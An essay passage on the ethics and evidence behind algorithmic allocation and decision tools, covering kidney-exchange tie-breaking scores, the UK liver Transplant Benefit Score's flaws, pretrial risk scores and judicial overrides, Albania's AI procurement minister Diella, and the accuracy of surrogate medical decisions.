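The program uses these scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then solves the problem again, considering only plans that reach this number, and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. A plan that saves two people can therefore never beat one that saves three, whatever the patients' scores. Freedman and colleagues insisted on this because their survey didn't ask anyone to weigh one patient against several.

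Suppose patient 1 in the example is 30, drinks rarely and has had skin cancer, while patient 3 is 70, drinks rarely and is otherwise healthy. Patient 1 gets the kidney because their score is higher, at 0.236 against 0.070. According to the model, about 77% of participants would agree, since 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.070) ≈ 0.77. But the program will favour patient 1 in every such tie, so the minority's view has no effect. A weighted lottery would give patient 3 some chance of getting the kidney.

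To test the scores' effect, the researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Both the ordinary program and the one with scores matched about 62% of all pairs. The ordinary program treated the eight types of patient alike, while the one with scores matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of this difference was among hard-to-match pairs, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Both programs matched other pairs at similarly high rates.

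The researchers also tried scores that kept the same order but were almost equal, running from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, so a committee would only have to agree on the order of the patients, not on how much more one matters than another. This holds only if the scores are used just to break ties. If an exchange let a high score outweigh an extra transplant, the differences between scores would matter a great deal.

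### Do the scores capture how people decide?

The scores describe the participants' combined choices fairly well. A history of skin cancer cuts a patient's score to between 24% and 35% of what it would otherwise be, whatever the patient's age and drinking habits, so the group weighed cancer roughly consistently. But this doesn't show that individuals weighed the factors this way, since a group in which some people looked only at age and others only at drinking could produce similar averages.

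The reasons behind the choices are also unclear. Participants penalised heavy drinking more than past cancer, perhaps because they blamed the drinkers for their illness or because they expected a transplant to do them less good. The survey can't separate these motives, although they would justify different rules. If the concern is how much a transplant would help, a heavy drinker with an excellent prognosis shouldn't be penalised.

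People's answers can also change with the wording of moral dilemmas, and even their order, as Conitzer and colleagues pointed out in 2017. A system meant to predict people's judgments would have to reproduce these effects, while one meant to judge coherently should avoid them. Freedman and colleagues shuffled the pairings and swapped the patients' positions on the screen for half the participants, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where the weights would have to cover more than two ages and patients, donors and doctors would have to help set them.

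### The UK's liver score

Until March 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went first to the local transplant centre, which gave priority to its sickest suitable patient. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has offered many livers to named patients on a national list. The list had 781 people on it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's report for 2024–25.

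Most countries have traditionally allocated livers by urgency, partly because it is difficult to predict how well a patient will do after a transplant (*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*). The UK chose to allocate by benefit, meaning the extra survival that a transplant brings. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared several rules with the existing system. In it, allocating by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life. The simulation didn't test the model's predictions against a doctor's, but no doctor could estimate how long hundreds of strangers would live with and without a particular liver in the short time before surgeons have to use it.

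Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models built from national records. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. According to slides from NHS Blood and Transplant, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Let *S*₀(*t*) be the chance that the patient is still alive after *t* years without a transplant, and *S*₁(*t*) the chance with this particular liver. The Transplant Benefit Score is the area between the two curves over five years:

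score = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

The area under the first five years of a survival curve is the average number of those years that such a patient would live. The score is therefore the number of years gained out of the next five, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that most groups of patients live about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Since survival after a transplant hardly varies, the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without one. In practice the score largely measures need, though its supporters promoted it mainly for taking survival after the transplant into account.

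### Patients with cancer

One flaw, which Narayanan and colleagues explain, was that the model predicted a patient with hepatocellular carcinoma, a common type of liver cancer, would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. A longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score. Patients with cancer rarely got livers through the scheme in its first three years. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the flaw in a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

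This probably happened because the developers fitted separate equations for the two groups, using different sets of records. The cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) found that patients with liver cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it, but that their livers tend to work better. Most patients without cancer therefore gain more from a transplant. So it could be right to rank many cancer patients below other patients, but it makes no sense for a cancer diagnosis to improve a given patient's predicted survival.

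Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) replied in defence of the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. Their case, as summarised in a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article, is that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also stressed that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. These are reasonable points about who should get a liver first, but they don't explain why cancer should lengthen anyone's predicted life without a transplant.

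NHS Blood and Transplant had updated the score's estimates in October 2022, five months before the letter appeared. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

### Younger patients

The second flaw comes from the five-year limit, which can reverse the order of two patients. The figures below are an invented example.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
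| Years lived out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Years lived out of the next five, without one | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Score | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Remaining life with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Remaining life without one | 5 | 3 |
| Lifetime gain | 30 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 18 more years from it. The developers chose a five-year period because they had no data for a longer one. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned them about the effect on young patients.

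The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, her doctors knew little about the score, and she learned that they couldn't override it and she couldn't appeal. Officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the calculation. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill.

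Attia and others' 2024 modelling study of Scottish patients supported much of this. It found that older patients could have a greater predicted benefit than many younger people with severe disease, even if the older patients weren't ill enough to join the list. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) quotes this finding in a joint statement by seven patient organisations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood.

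One argument for a short horizon is that the older patient in the table is likely to die sooner, while the younger one has more time to wait for another liver. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info. But this argument assumes that young patients eventually reach the front of the queue when they become sick enough, which the specialist in Birmingham denied. A short horizon also fits poorly with one of the aims listed on NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, which is to get more years of life from donated livers, because a score that stops at five years can't measure most of those years.

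A longer horizon might change the order less than the invented example suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates an average gain of 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years for older patients. These averages also stop at a cut-off, although a later one, and patients who received a transplant may have differed from those who didn't. Even so, people in their sixties may gain about as much as people in their forties.

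Whether to favour the young is a moral question as well as a statistical one. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, the model implies that about 93% of participants would give the kidney to a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks rather than to an otherwise identical 70-year-old. British patients might feel differently about livers, but few would probably have chosen a rule that favours older patients because of a gap in the data.

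### What has changed since

The record since 2018 is mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival a year after the transplant hasn't changed significantly. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the score saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that some of the improvement came from moving to a national list, which would also have helped under a simpler rule.

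NHS Blood and Transplant has kept adjusting the score. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It also set up a formal review, and PSC Support's *NLOS* page discussed the draft report in September 2025. The draft recommended that a new scheme should not use age without adjustment, and that patients should be able to appeal straight away. It also called for a simpler, needs-based score that accounts for quality of life, and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. According to PSC Support, the review noted that some agreed changes had still not taken effect after more than five years.

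Taking quality of life into account can put disabled people at a disadvantage, because some health systems value a future year less if the patient will live it with a disability. PSC Support instead wants to give more priority to people who are suffering badly now. One patient in the joint statement described itching so severe that she could hardly sleep, which a measure based only on the risk of death would not capture.

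Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant doesn't seem to have announced a replacement for the score since then.

### Checking a plan and checking a prediction

A reviewer can check that each donor in a kidney plan is compatible with the patient, that no pair appears twice and that the number of transplants is right. If she finds a plan with 41 transplants when the program has proposed 40, the program has made a mistake. Conitzer's comparison with a human solution is useful here because she can examine both plans before anyone operates and see which patients would lose out under each. She knows what the exchange is counting, though she can't determine from these checks whether it should count transplants, years of life or something else.

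A liver score contains two predictions, how long a patient would live with a transplant and how long without one, and at most one of them can be checked. If a patient gets the liver, nobody learns how long she would have lived without it. Even the prediction that can be checked is hard to judge from one case. If the model gives a patient a 90% chance of surviving a year and he dies within the year, the prediction may still have been sound, since it implies that about one in ten such patients will die.

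Errors in the model's predictions become visible only across many patients. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of a certain type of patient will die within a year, but the true figure is 20%. Among ten such patients, reviewers would see two deaths on average instead of one. But two or more deaths would occur 26% of the time even if the model were right, so they would learn very little. Among 100 patients, they would see 20 deaths on average, and 20 or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the model were right. A doctor who sees a few such patients a year could easily miss the error.

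Past records can also mislead the people who build and check the model. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted fewer complications from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Those patients did have fewer complications, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. In the same way, a liver model learns about survival on the waiting list from patients whom doctors had not yet chosen for a transplant.

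Reviewers can find some faults without waiting for deaths by changing one fact about an imaginary patient and seeing what happens to the score. If adding cancer lengthens the predicted survival, something is wrong. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the letter's co-authors, built a web calculator with his team that lets anyone do this, and Meredith used it to discover how much her age counted against her. The test works even if nobody understands the equations, so Conitzer's warning about decisions that people can't follow applies less strongly when outsiders can run the model themselves. But the test catches only results that look absurd, so it would miss a prediction that is 10% too low.

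No check on accuracy would have revealed the age problem. The model correctly predicted that younger patients were more likely to live through the next five years. The mistake was choosing a five-year period. As with kidneys, someone has to choose what to maximise before the computer starts. The patient group that objected in 2015 could do so without understanding the 28 factors, because it only needed to know what the score measured.

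Surgeons could decline a liver offered to a patient with a high score, and one patient received 34 offers, but they couldn't obtain a liver through the scheme for a patient whose score was wrongly low. Doctors have more discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which NHS Blood and Transplant still offers to centres instead of named patients. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. PSC Support says this route has been a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors could use it to help patients whom the score had disadvantaged. It wants to keep the arrangement until a new scheme has proved fair.

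## Transparency of process: risk scores for pretrial release

American judges are free to overrule a pretrial risk score, whereas doctors couldn't override the UK liver score for a patient it had ranked too low. Soon after an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and whether he must first deposit money as cash bail. Releasing him may put other people at risk, but holding him takes away his freedom, and perhaps his job, before a court has found him guilty.

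The argument for using a risk score is that its process is transparent. Officials publish the rule in advance, researchers can test it on past cases, and two defendants with the same record get the same result. Judges differ from one another, and one judge may be stricter this month than last. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dane County, Wisconsin, looked into scores partly because of concern about possible racial disparities.

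### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which relies on nine facts about the defendant. Most concern criminal history, and they include age but not race or gender. The PSA produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation using its own table, which reflects local resources and how much risk the community will accept.

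*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a similar tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool assigns points to each fact and adds them into a score from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The points below are invented, but the method is the same.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 21 at arrest | 4 |
| Two earlier felony convictions | 6 |
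| Another charge pending | 5 |
| On probation | 3 |
| Total | 18 |

Suppose 18 points convert to a score of 4, and the same defendant scores 5 for the risk of missing court. In this city, those two scores lead to a recommendation to release him on the condition that he reports to an officer in person. A score of 6 for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score, and about 16% of defendants are in that group.

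The defendant's lawyer can check the sum. If the pending charge belongs to someone else with the same name, correcting the error lowers the score by five points. But the sum can't determine how much risk justifies jailing a person, which the city decided when it set the cutoff between 5 and 6.

### New York on paper, Kentucky in practice

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated how much a model could improve on judges' decisions about pretrial release. They used records of arrests in New York City, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The estimate was difficult to make because the records show outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, and nobody knows whether those jailed would have come back to court.

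The researchers partly got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so both groups see similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 people out of 100 and the strict ones release 80. The researchers know the outcomes for the lenient judges' 90, so they can work out what would have happened if the 10 with the highest predicted risk had been jailed too. If the remaining 80 miss court less often than the strict judges' 80, the model is better than the strict judges at choosing whom to jail.

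Their main simulation found that the model could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed appearances. To get these figures, they used the records of people whom judges had released to estimate how similar defendants who were jailed would have behaved. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports a later study in which Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This makes a large gain plausible. But the simulated gains depend on the model's choices taking effect, and in a real court a judge still decides.

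*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) uses more than a million criminal cases to study the effects of a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed appearances and new crimes rose, and racial disparities in detention didn't change once Stevenson allowed for different regional trends.

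### When judges overrule the score

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges went against the tool's recommendation in 18% of cases. Out of every 100 defendants, they detained about ten who were recommended for release and released about eight who were recommended for detention. If judges had always followed the tool, they would therefore have jailed about the same number of people, but not all the same people.

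Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides improved on the tool, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges. They compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct even if she judges risk perfectly. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 10% of the judges beat the tool when they overrode it, while about 90% did worse, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

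The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing a case in which a different defendant was accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, which is the kind of inconsistency a fixed rule is meant to prevent.

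The 90% figure depends on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Allowing for anything from the best to the worst possible behaviour, the share of underperforming judges could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers narrowed this range by extrapolating from the random assignment of judges, and several versions of the method gave similar results.

Recommendations also affect what judges decide. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases where judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a judge has less to fear from a mistaken decision if the tool recommended it.

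### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

An experiment can avoid some of these statistical problems. In Dane County, researchers calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but showed it to the court in only half of them, chosen essentially at random. One defendant from this period, Eddie Armstrong, had several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. PBS Wisconsin reports that the commissioner considered his case a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation to release him without cash bail. Armstrong came to court two months later but broke his promise that October. One case is weak evidence either way, so the comparison between the two halves matters more.

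Commissioners who saw the score moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But Danser and colleagues found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the score and 27% without it.

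Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial and found that the score didn't make decisions more accurate. They also estimated that always following the PSA's recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to people, because it would have imposed cash bail on more defendants who didn't need it. Replacing the judge with a large language model would have been worse too.

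The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic one. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured only how well the tool ranked people. The Dane County analysis evaluated the recommendations as given, and these were often harsher than the human decisions. Part of the poor result in Dane County may therefore come from the cutoffs the county chose. The ranking was also weak there, since defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores.

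The risk score takes no account of gender, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that judges in Dane County who saw it became more lenient towards women, while their decisions about men hardly changed. A rule that is the same for everybody can still lead to unequal treatment if judges choose when to follow it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. Judges there were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges demanded cash about 80% of the time if they hadn't seen the recommendation and about 72% of the time if they had. *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review of the research, calls the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions "modest or nonexistent".

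Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant will do if released without bail. A high score doesn't distinguish people who will commit another crime whatever the judge decides from people whom bail would deter. Only about 5% of defendants in Dane County seem to have been in the second group, so even a perfect forecast of risk would have given judges few chances to prevent crime by setting bail.

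### Letting a supermajority overrule

Letting any judge overrule the score brings back much of the inconsistency, but if nobody can overrule it, its mistakes stand, including obvious ones such as jailing a defendant who has since become too ill to walk. Conitzer's compromise is to let a supermajority of human judges overrule the score.

Suppose a tool gets 150 recommendations wrong out of 1,000. Each judge, voting independently, objects to 70% of the wrong recommendations but also to 30% of the right ones. With these invented figures, the results depend heavily on how many judges must agree:

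| Who can overrule | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right ones overturned | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Any single judge | 105 | 255 | 300 |
| Three of five judges | 126 | 139 | 163 |
| Four of five judges | 79 | 26 | 97 |
| All five judges | 25 | 2 | 127 |

A single judge who is right 70% of the time does harm here because most of the tool's recommendations were already right. Requiring four of five judges to object prevents most of that harm and still corrects about half of the tool's mistakes. It also makes bribery harder and limits the damage from judges with no skill. If judges object to 30% of right and wrong recommendations alike, the four-of-five rule produces about 172 wrong decisions, compared with 360 for a single judge.

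The advantage shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. A notorious crime by somebody on release could frighten all five at once, and an election could put pressure on several of them. Judges could at least vote without seeing one another's votes.

The time required looks manageable. The mid-Atlantic city in the study had about 30 cases a day, and judges disagreed with the tool in five or six of them. If five judges each spent five minutes on each of those cases, they would spend a little over two hours a day in total. The defendant should also be able to ask for a vote, because otherwise he would have no remedy when a judge accepts a bad recommendation without thinking.

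Conitzer's proposal therefore seems sound for unusual cases, provided some of the judges are skilled, but it is a poor way to correct a bad rule. If panels keep overruling the tool for the same kind of defendant, the county should publicly change the tool's points so that similar defendants don't need four votes to get the same treatment.

### A public table and a secret model

Some tools are much more transparent than others. With the PSA, the judge receives the scores, the nine facts and the events in the defendant's record that produced them, so a mistake in the record is visible. Equivant, which owns COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, treats the formula as a trade secret. A court that commits to COMPAS still gets a fixed policy, but a defendant can't recalculate his score or see how much each answer counted. Auditors can test a secret model only if they have access to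 it or to enough of its results.

Publishing a complex model's code doesn't completely solve this. Kleinberg and colleagues' model combined a large number of decision trees, which no defence lawyer could work through during a short hearing. Angelova and colleagues found that the simple points system in the city they studied performed almost as well as a model of that type, so a court seems to give up little accuracy in pretrial cases by choosing a table that people can check.

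A public table isn't necessarily fair or accurate. The criminal records it uses partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. But because Dane County used a fixed score, researchers could calculate it for every defendant and show that it predicted poorly. Testing commissioners' private hunches would have been much harder.

### Is a defendant owed a human decision?

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that letting a risk score make grave decisions would wrong the people concerned even if the score were public, accurate and unbiased. She thinks a defendant deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". One of a judge's duties to a defendant is what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed simply as moral agents. For Susienka, this requires a person to make the decision, understand what it means for the defendant's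 life, and take responsibility for it. A machine can't do that, and an official who merely reads out its answer doesn't.

Susienka doubts that a power to override would be enough, because judges face pressure to go along with the machine and may end up mainly taking the blame for it. Evidence from pretrial courts doesn't support her worry about pressure. Automation bias may affect some judges, but those in Utah rejected the PSA's recommendation in more than half of all cases. She also worries about how handing over such decisions affects the people who do it. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a particular person may start to question the law, and a society that automates the task loses that prompt to reconsider it.

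The strongest reply is that many defendants don't get this kind of attention from judges now. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant nothing. In Utah, judges decided from paper files without a hearing. A judge who jails a defendant because someone else committed a violent crime hasn't judged that defendant's own case either. If most judges' overrides make the choice of whom to jail worse, a court could probably jail fewer people with no more misconduct, and some defendants are in jail because a human made the decision.

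Susienka could answer that courts should give judges more time instead of giving up on them. She accepts, though, that a defendant from a group that courts have long treated unfairly might prefer a machine, and she would allow it. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and thinks the public should help choose them.

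The objection is much stronger for detention than for release. Few people would feel degraded if a points table let them go home without seeing a judge. A court could release everyone whom the table recommends releasing and require a judge to decide on the rest, much as Medicare's pilot lets software approve a treatment but not refuse one. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city would then have had about five defendants a day, which leaves time for a proper hearing with a lawyer. But they could no longer detain the ten in every 100 whom they now hold against the tool's advice. A few of those are probably dangerous in ways that only a good judge would notice, and the court could keep the supermajority vote for them.

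## Personal stake: Albania's AI minister for public contracts

Most courts don't let a judge hear a case in which she has money at stake or a relative on one side. The principle that no one should judge their own case applies equally to officials who award contracts, and it doesn't require proof of dishonesty. An honest person may still misjudge a case without noticing, which is presumably why Conitzer lists a personal stake, along with drink and tiredness, among the things that impair judgment.

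Self-serving bias is the tendency to see whatever benefits oneself as fair. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) measured it in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* by having pairs of students bargain over a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Both read the same evidence, and each privately guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for an accurate guess. They then tried to agree on a settlement.

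When the students knew their side before reading the evidence, those representing the motorcyclist guessed $18,555 higher on average than their opponents, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who learned their side only after reading, the guesses differed by $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. This suggests that much of the bias came from how people read the evidence, and the bonus for accuracy didn't remove it. Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reports that telling participants about the bias beforehand didn't help either. The usual remedy is therefore to give the decision to someone else, which is harder in a small country, where that person may also know one of the parties.

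### From help desk to cabinet

Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, calls his country "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody. To fight corruption in public contracts, he turned to an AI system called Diella. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports his argument that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffees and doesn't fear reprisals. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying that Diella "has no personal interests". Awarding a contract is a moral decision, because it favours one bidder's claim over another's and spends public money.

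Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's digital systems, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). Parliament approved his new cabinet on 18 September, with Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence. The government showed a recorded video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

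Rama also made a much weaker claim. El País quotes him as saying that the government wasn't delegating final decisions to Diella, only the fast processing of data. If officials still make the final decisions, their relatives can still influence them. A program that ranks the bids might make favouritism easier to spot, because an official who rejected the top bid would have to explain why, but it wouldn't eliminate corruption.

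A year later, Diella doesn't seem to have awarded any contracts. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, reports that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) concluded in September 2026 that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told BIRN that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

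In November Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, and Albania's public broadcaster covered the news the same day (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that Gjoni would soon join Diella and that the two would then have much greater control over procurement, so his claims about tenders were still about the future.

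The chatbot has a better record. In a government video from the same month, covered in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed to have handled more than 3 million interactions and helped with over 160,000 officially stamped documents. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that online applications replaced the old practice of bribing officials to get documents quickly. This is the best support for Rama's argument, since officials can't take bribes to speed up a certificate if they can't delay it. But issuing a certificate mostly means checking whether someone is entitled to it, while choosing a builder for a hospital requires someone to decide what counts as a good bid before the software can apply that judgment.

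### The investigation of the agency

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors for corruption and organised crime announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. The prosecutors suspect senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group in return for bribes. According to Antena 3's summary, neither woman had been formally charged as of January.

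That had changed by August 2026, when the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published its own investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises it. Prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and had also charged two owners of technology companies. Prosecutors were still investigating and had not indicted any of the accused, and no court had found anyone guilty.

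The case shows that an agency can be responsible for an anti-corruption system while prosecutors investigate the agency's leaders for corruption. It doesn't show that an AI system rigged a contract or that corrupt people built one. Nobody has reported evidence that Diella was used for fraud, and according to OCCRP, its development wasn't among the suspect tenders.

The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who must answer for Diella's decisions. A September 2026 report in the Uruguayan El País mentions no ruling. According to Tirana Times, the president's decree appointing the government made Rama directly responsible for Diella, but El País reports that the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Both can be true, because answering to parliament for a ministry is different from being liable for a wrongly awarded contract.

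Making Rama responsible gives voters someone to hold to account, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. As prime minister, he oversees AKSHI, the agency that runs Diella, and Diella is supposed to clean up his own government's contracts. It would be better for an independent audit office to run such a system.

### Where the stake goes

Suppose a program scores two bids for a contract on price and on experience. The figures are invented.

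| Bidder | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 74 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 74.5 | 76 |

Bidder A wins if price counts for more than about 64% of the total score, and bidder B wins if it counts for less. Either choice is easy to defend in public. An official whose cousin owns bidder B only has to set the weight at 60%, and the program will award the contract to the cousin's company without itself being biased. An auditor who checks whether the program applied its criteria correctly will find nothing wrong.

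According to Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, Diella would manage a virtual file on every company under the new procurement model, so businesses would no longer collect documents for each bid. This would save honest companies a lot of paperwork, but it would also let whoever maintains the files lower company A's experience score by leaving out a finished project.

Some corruption happens outside what the software records. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors suspect somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that is true, the files would have shown only that a bidder had dropped his complaints.

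So automation removes the official's personal stake only if the people who build the system, write its criteria and supply its data have no stake. Otherwise the conflict of interest moves to them, as in Medicare's pilot, where the vendors have a financial interest in refusals. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told El País that AI could become a black box that centralises power if the system using it lacks integrity. She has a political reason to criticise Rama, but the concern is sound, because one person who can change the weights might now be able to corrupt hundreds of contracts, which used to require corrupting many officials.

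The same concentration could also be useful. It is easier to check the finances of 20 people who maintain a scoring system than those of every official who handles a tender, and the maintainers' work leaves a record. The government could publish the criteria before it knows who will bid and log every later change to the company files. Separate teams could write the criteria and run the software, so that one corrupt employee couldn't do both.

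Rama's latest plan includes one real safeguard. He now says that the process won't be "closed off on Diella's screen" and that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand. Losing bidders have their own stake in the result, but it motivates them to look for errors that an official might prefer to miss. Contracts are also rarely so urgent that there is no time for a review. So Conitzer's milder verdict on impaired judgment, that the risk is limited where review is possible, is plausible for procurement if the reviewers don't answer to the people who wrote the criteria. Inspecting the pages helps less if the criteria favoured somebody from the start, so losing bidders would also need a way to challenge the criteria.

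### When relatives decide for a patient

Relatives sometimes have a personal stake in a decision they are asked to make. When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia, doctors often ask the family whether to continue treatment. The family is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, but a son may inherit the house or be paying for the nursing home, and a wife may be unable to face losing her husband.

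*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients and their surrogates, the people chosen or likely to decide for them, the same questions about imaginary medical situations. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) also reports that surrogates misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

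A personal stake probably explains few of these errors, since the relatives were answering a questionnaire and had nothing to gain from their answers. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin et al., 2001) found that relatives' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. For example, a daughter who would want every possible treatment may assume that her mother would too. Relatives making real decisions also face guilt, grief and sometimes financial interests, so their predictions could be less accurate, although they may also think harder when the choice is real.

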